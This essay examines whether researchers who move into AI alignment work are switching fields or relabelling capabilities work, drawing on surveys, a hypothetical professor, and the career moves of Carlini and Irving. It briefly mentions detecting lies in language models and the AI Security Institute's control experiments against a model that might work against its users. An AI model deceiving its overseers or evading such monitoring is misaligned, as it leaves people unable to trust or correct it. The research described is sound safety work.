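One reply to the charge is that useful work is useful whatever its motive. If a researcher who only wanted a grant finds a way to stop models from lying, the method works as well as it would if she feared extinction. This is right when other people can check the result. When they can't, they depend on her judgement about what to test and report, and none of the ten papers in the pilot study cited an independent check of its main claim. The reply also doesn't settle the dispute over WebGPT, which was certainly useful, but not everyone agrees that it was useful for safety.

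Relabelled work also costs funders money. Suppose 5 of 20 equal grants go to projects that would have gone ahead unchanged without the money. The funder has paid for 20 projects but made only 15 possible, so each of those 15 has cost a third more than the grant itself.

Marks and others reply that the border between safety and capabilities is unclear, and that researchers who are too cautious about crossing it do worse science. Ngo agrees that the distinction has broken down. He tried to rescue it and now thinks that people should stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry. Some cases are still clear, though. A filter that blocks attacks on an existing model is safety work, and a larger training run that happens to raise TruthfulQA scores is not. In the unclear cases, it is harder to show that someone has relabelled capabilities work as safety work.

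Ngo suggests in the comments that people ask how many steps separate a project from the hard part of the problem. For example, training a larger model is two steps away if the aim is to let others study human feedback, so that somebody can later learn to supervise systems more capable than people. Each step is a bet that somebody will take the next one, and Ngo thinks the last step here has hardly happened.

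A third reply is that newcomers bring skill, whatever attracted them. Even Ngo calls the work on human feedback impressive engineering, and Marks says that companies can assign researchers who are not mainly motivated by safety to alignment work on their products. But skilled people usually stay close to what they know, so an engineer who is now called an alignment researcher may go on improving models. Her new colleagues may not object, since most respondents to AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers saw no conflict between alignment work and improving models. Krueger also recalls that most people who took up alignment around 2020 did not engage seriously with extinction, which suggests that skilled newcomers often lacked that concern.

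Newcomers can waste their skill without being careerists. One commenter thought many junior researchers had done so on AI control, which studies how to limit the harm a model can do even if its goals are wrong. In the commenter's view, grants and training programmes had pushed them to start experiments within days, before they understood why the field's founders had chosen to work on it.

### Telling a switch from a new label

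A reader can compare a researcher's papers from before and after the new label appeared, ignoring words such as "safety" and "alignment". If the problem, the data and most of the references are the same, only the label has changed. The label can still be honest, as it is for the older group of interpretability researchers.

Another sign is whether the result would still matter if nobody trained a more capable model for five years. A way to detect lies in existing models would, but a training method that makes models more truthful only because they know more would not. Readers can check whether the method makes a model safer than others of equal ability. This sign wrongly counts against theoretical work on supervising systems more capable than people, which matters only if capability grows.

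The most informative sign of a researcher's motives is what they do when the grant ends, but it also takes the longest to appear. Someone who keeps working on alignment with general funds, or for less money, probably has a reason other than the grant. But a researcher who stops may have wanted only the grant, or may have been unable to afford to continue, as rmoehn was.

A hypothetical professor has spent years making language models answer factual questions more accurately. In the three years before she wins a grant for "truthful AI", 1 of her 12 papers mentions alignment. During the three-year grant, 9 of her 10 papers do.

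Seven of the 10 papers continue her old project. Her model's score on a truthfulness test rises from 50% to 57%, but its score on general tests also rises, from 60% to 68%. Other models that score 68% on the general tests also score about 57% for truthfulness, so her model is no more truthful than its ability would predict. The other three papers use signals inside a model to detect when it is lying. On the same model, with the same general scores, her method reduces the share of undetected lies from 40% to 15%.

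| Sign | Papers on accuracy | Papers on detecting lies |
|---|---|---|
| Subject before and after | The same | New |
| Value if capability stood still | None left | Remains |
| During the grant | 7 papers | 3 papers |
| In the two years after it | 4 papers | 5 papers, paid for from general funds |

When the grant ends, a critic can point out that seven of her ten papers are old work with a new label. Two years later, most of her new papers are about detecting lies, so she has switched, if only narrowly. If she had published nothing on lies after the grant ended, the critic would have been right about her work. Neither outcome would show why she applied. She may have wanted the money and become interested while writing the proposal, as may have happened to some applicants in the Swedish grant study.

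### What accusers have to gain

Nobody has a direct measure of motive, and people who accuse others of careerism often have interests of their own. Ngo writes partly to persuade talented people to do more foundational research, the kind he does himself. A commenter told him that his contrarian essays had probably earned him more respect than his time at OpenAI. Ngo acknowledged that he recommends sacrifices while benefiting from the money and prestige his old job gave him. Marks had an interest too, since he was defending work that he leads at Anthropic.

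Ren and colleagues may have had an interest in concluding that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for the field, since many of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which has its own research programme. But Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director and a co-author of the study, helped create two of the tests that followed capability most closely, ETHICS and a set of misleading photographs called ImageNet-A. The team also published its code, so others can repeat the calculation, whereas nobody can check Ngo's memory of how colleagues justified a project in 2021 in the same way.

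Ngo proposes that researchers state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and say so when a belief proves wrong or their reasons change. He argues that if Amodei had announced that Anthropic did not intend to advance capabilities, its staff and the alignment community could have responded when the company began advancing them. Similarly, funders could ask applicants what they would work on without the grant and what result would make them abandon the new subject. Applicants might not answer candidly, but the funder could compare their answers with what they published five years later.

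## Academics and industry researchers compared

A professor can usually choose her own subject, and a permanent post protects her if the choice proves unpopular, but she depends on grants and on students who want to work with her. An engineer at a frontier lab has strong models and a high salary, but her managers direct her work and may stop her from publishing it. An academic who accepts the catastrophic risk arguments can therefore start an alignment project without asking anyone, though perhaps not on the models she would most like to study. An industry researcher may have the right models but still need her employer's agreement.

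Researchers who move into alignment often change sector at about the same time. Bowman and Duvenaud were professors when they became worried about AI and joined Anthropic later, so a survey that reached them at Anthropic would have counted them as industry researchers. A fair comparison would group people by where they worked before they moved into alignment, and nobody appears to have published one.

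### Computing power and access to models

Eastwood reports in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school, that universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. Companies have since pulled ahead because they have more computing power and data, which also helps them hire. Academic teams still publish most AI papers and more of the unconventional ones, but industry-only teams are several times more likely to produce the best-performing models.

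The resource gap between universities and industry has grown quickly, according to Transformer. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars and a dedicated team of highly paid engineers.

Few alignment projects involve training a frontier model. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. A university group can send questions to a commercial chatbot, or look inside a smaller model that its developer has released. But it can't read the internal signals of the strongest closed models or repeat the training that produced them. An academic therefore has a good reason to join a lab to study whether such a model is hiding something, but almost no reason to join one to study the mathematics of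 superposition. There appear to be no current figures on how much computing power alignment researchers in each sector can use, and an average wouldn't show these differences between problems.

Researchers' beliefs about access may matter as much as the access itself. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, and that work done without access can feel less relevant. But some AI company employees report having little more access than academics, so an academic might join a lab in the hope of access that she doesn't get.

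Like salaries, access to models explains why researchers move to a lab better than it explains why they choose alignment, because a capabilities job there comes with the same access. Access can be decisive only for someone who already wants to work on alignment and is choosing where to do it.

### Who decides what a researcher can publish

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was relatively well insulated from the company's commercial side and there was still room for research without an obvious product. From around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules on what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about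 how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said people avoided projects they didn't expect to pass the review.

A former OpenAI researcher also said that staff could claim AI would be good much more easily than they could make claims about its downsides. If that is typical, the review is hardest on safety researchers, because their most important results are often about a model's faults. That would give them a reason to leave that capabilities researchers lack. But these accounts come from one or two unnamed people at one company, and others may have found the review less of a burden.

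Academics don't need a company's permission to publish, but the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. American federal agencies have also shown little interest in funding alignment research.

### Sector differences in the 2022 interviews

Gates's 97 interviewees included 66 people who worked only in academia (68%), 21 who worked only in industry (22%), seven who did both and three at research institutes. Of the 68 academics who gave a view on both risk arguments, 44% accepted both. Industry researchers accepted both slightly less often, but the difference was well within the margin of error. With at most 28 people in the industry group, the gap would have had to be roughly 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

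Academics also seemed somewhat more interested in doing alignment research. Among the 51 people whose answers the team could classify, 13 of the 40 with a university post (32%) were interested in alignment or already working on it, compared with three of the other 11 (27%). If one more of those 11 had been interested, their share would have been 36%, higher than the academics' share. A survey would need about 1,300 people from each sector to detect a real five-point gap reliably.

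All three interviewees who were already doing alignment research worked at universities. The frontier labs also employed alignment researchers in early 2022, so this may only reflect who answered the invitation. Gates thought the low response rate favoured people with time to spare. If engineers have less spare time than doctoral students, the interviewees from industry were probably less typical of their colleagues than those from universities were of theirs.

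Industry researchers leaned towards shorter timelines, but the effect was weak and the numbers were very low. Gates noted that the interviews did not particularly support the usual claim that industry has short timelines and academia long ones. Half of the interviewees with industry jobs worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees. The industry category covers engineers who improve recommendations at a giant retailer as well as people who train frontier models, so it could easily hide a real difference between academics and frontier lab staff.

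### Which sector worried more in the 2022 survey?

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reached far more people than Gates did, but two summaries of its results by sector appear to contradict each other. Gates concluded from graphs in a forum post, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, that industry researchers were more worried than academics. According to the post's summary, academics were "significantly more concerned" about existential risk.

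In both summaries, more respondents in industry than in academia put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control of AI at 5% or higher. Loss of control is the danger most closely related to alignment.

The conflict concerns AI risk more broadly. Gates recorded industry as more worried on a question about how likely human-level AI, assuming it will exist one day, is to have an extremely bad effect such as extinction. The post's summary mentions only "existential risk", which could refer to that question or to another about extinction from future AI advances. Gates and the post may be describing different questions, or one account may be based on a graph read the wrong way round. Gates commented on the post before publication but did not independently check its results.

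If the post's summary refers to the general extinction question, its findings that academics are more worried in general but less worried about control are consistent only if many academics feared another route to extinction, such as misuse. This is because anyone who sees a 5% chance of extinction through loss of control should see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI overall.

The word "significantly" also needs caution. The post's graphs have error bars of one standard error. If two such bars just fail to overlap, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The shares are also unstable because the 5% threshold was the median answer in 2023, so a small change of opinion could move many people across it.

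The post used public data, so anyone could settle the matter by splitting the answers to each question by employer. Until then, the safest reading is that industry researchers worried more about losing control, but that it is unclear which sector worried more about AI overall. Even the finding about control may not hold for frontier labs, which publish too little for such surveys to cover them well.

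Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita surveyed American AI researchers about computing power. They first collected more than 27,000 addresses from conference and journal papers, but academics made up too much of the list, so they used LinkedIn to find technical staff at AI start-ups, as they explained in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). Anyone who compares motives by sector would need to do something similar for frontier labs.

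### Employer or job?

Field sorted his respondents into academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers, and averaged their agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
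| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Industry respondents were slightly less worried than academics on the first two statements, the opposite of how Gates interpreted the 2022 survey. But the gaps are small, and a difference as large as the one on overstated risks would occur by chance about four times in ten. Industry respondents also most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time, which doesn't fit well with the view that people in industry are impatient with safety.

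A larger share of industry respondents than academics wanted to build AGI as fast as possible (36% against 23%). The industry group had 18 members, but the published percentages fit only 14 respondents, so the 36% probably represents five people.

The few safety researchers differed much more from the academics and industry professionals than those two groups did from each other. Field's categories also limit the comparison. A professor who had switched to alignment could describe herself as a safety researcher and so not be counted among the academics. The remaining academics and industry professionals are then mostly people who have not switched, so comparing them can't show whether more switchers come from academia or industry.

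The difference is clearer when the industry researchers work at frontier labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They came from labs such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

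Lab researchers may take explosive growth more seriously than academics do because they see unreleased models speeding up their own work. People who already expect it may also be more likely to apply to a lab, and employees have an interest in believing that their company's product will transform the world. Twenty-five interviews are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Carlini's move from DeepMind to Anthropic

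Nicholas Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, including how attackers can make a model fail or reveal private data. In March 2025, after seven years at Google, he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) is a shortened version of the explanation he sent to his colleagues.

He mainly complained that DeepMind's leadership no longer supported his kind of security and privacy research. Getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and he had managed to publish only by pushing them through regardless of the rules. He thinks research on security flaws should be "open by default", because people in the field have much to learn from one another and little time. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and blamed only the leadership.

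Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his view of publishing. As he understood it, the company publishes safety research but keeps its work on training the best models private. If so, a capabilities researcher there who misses publishing has a reason other than fear to move into safety. Carlini admitted that he had received special assurances and didn't know whether others would get them.

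He could also have started a security non-profit, which had attracted interest from several funders, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. Academia would probably have given him at least as much freedom to publish, so he must have wanted more than that. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. And he could leave a company after two months if it went badly, whereas he would want to commit to a non-profit or a university for two or three years.

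Carlini's stated reasons for choosing between employers were mostly about publishing, influence and his own strengths, although he was also worried about the security of AI systems. He did not mention human extinction or pay. He did not expect full AGI within two or three years, though he was very uncertain about this. He wrote down his reasons before he started the new job, so later experience can't have influenced them. However, he left out the details of his complaints, and someone about to join a company has reason to speak well of it.

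His subject stayed the same, so he did not switch fields. His case is more useful for understanding why someone who already wants to do alignment research might choose a lab over a university.

### Irving's case for working outside the companies

Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on the Sparrow chatbot, left DeepMind in December 2023 for the British government's AI Security Institute, where he became research director and later chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he wrote that he joined because he thought technical safety research was progressing too slowly and that coordination between AI developers and the rest of society needed more resources and a large contribution from governments.

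When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers. He believed that most of the research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, because companies had larger scale and deeper access to frontier models. He now calls this a "bad take". Some work does go most smoothly in a company, including reinforcement learning at full scale and experiments that need complete access to the internals of the strongest models. But he thinks people who work there easily come to see such work as the important part of the field, and that habit and groupthink then narrow what they try.

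Some research, such as the institute's work on AI control, began outside the companies. When that work started, no developer had defences against a model that might work against its users, so the institute's researchers simulated such defences, with one team defending and another attacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, though Irving does not claim the institute's experiments were the reason.

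Irving attributes his old opinion partly to "AI lab blinders". If he is right, lab researchers may overrate access because they have it, and academics may overrate it because friends at labs tell them it is important. His new opinion also suited his situation, since he was recruiting for the institute and about to start a non-profit for alignment research.

He had motives besides concern about AI. He called the institute his favourite job so far and the first organization he had known where everyone took AI seriously. He also enjoyed working on many different subjects. He was leaving to return to the San Francisco area for family reasons, so personal circumstances can lead researchers to leave jobs they love as well as to stay where they are.

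Carlini and Irving disagree about where safety research belongs, but they also work on different problems. Carlini wanted to change models before a company released them, which is hard to do from outside the company. Irving plans to pursue several approaches to alignment because he thinks no single one is very likely to work, and a small independent organization can choose approaches that the labs neglect.

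### Students as a reason for professors to move

Naomi Saphra has stayed in academia. When she spoke to Transformer, she was at Harvard and about to become a professor at Boston University. She said that safety research had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students who wanted to do it.

Professors need students, so a professor may take on students interested in alignment and end up with a project she would not have started on her own. In her 2024 paper with Sarah Wiegreffe, Saphra dryly explained why academics took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Krueger recalls professors dismissing their students' interest in alignment, which also suggests that students moved first and some supervisors followed.

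Saphra was mostly describing her colleagues, so her remarks are weaker evidence about motives than Carlini's and Irving's accounts of their own decisions. But Saphra's remarks suggest an influence with no obvious equivalent in industry, where managers rather than junior staff usually choose projects.

### Motives by sector

The table below labels each entry by its kind of evidence. "Measured" means that researchers counted or averaged the answers of people in the sector. "Reported" means that someone described the motive in an account or interview. "Conjectured" means that the motive is inferred from what each sector offers.

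| Motive | Academics | Industry researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk arguments | 44% of Gates's academics accepted both (measured) | Slightly fewer accepted both, within the margin of error (measured) |
| New models and timelines | Bengio changed direction after ChatGPT and GPT-4 (reported) | Lab staff take explosive growth more seriously than academics do (reported) |
| Colleagues and students | Students who want supervisors draw professors in (reported) | Irving valued colleagues who took AI seriously (reported) |
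| Discomfort with earlier work | Weaker for people whose work is far from frontier models (conjectured) | Coxon gave up pretraining because of it (reported) |
| Money and jobs | Those already interested wanted project ideas more than jobs (measured) | Those already interested wanted jobs and fellowships (measured) |
| Curiosity | Freedom to follow it without a manager's agreement (conjectured) | Little to lose by moving to interpretability on the same pay (conjectured) |
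| Practical usefulness | A way to get more out of language models (reported) | Products that follow instructions and sell better (reported) |
| Access to models | A reason to leave for a lab (reported) | Carlini wanted to influence models before release (reported) |
| Freedom to publish | A reason to stay at a university (conjectured) | Carlini changed companies partly for it (reported) |
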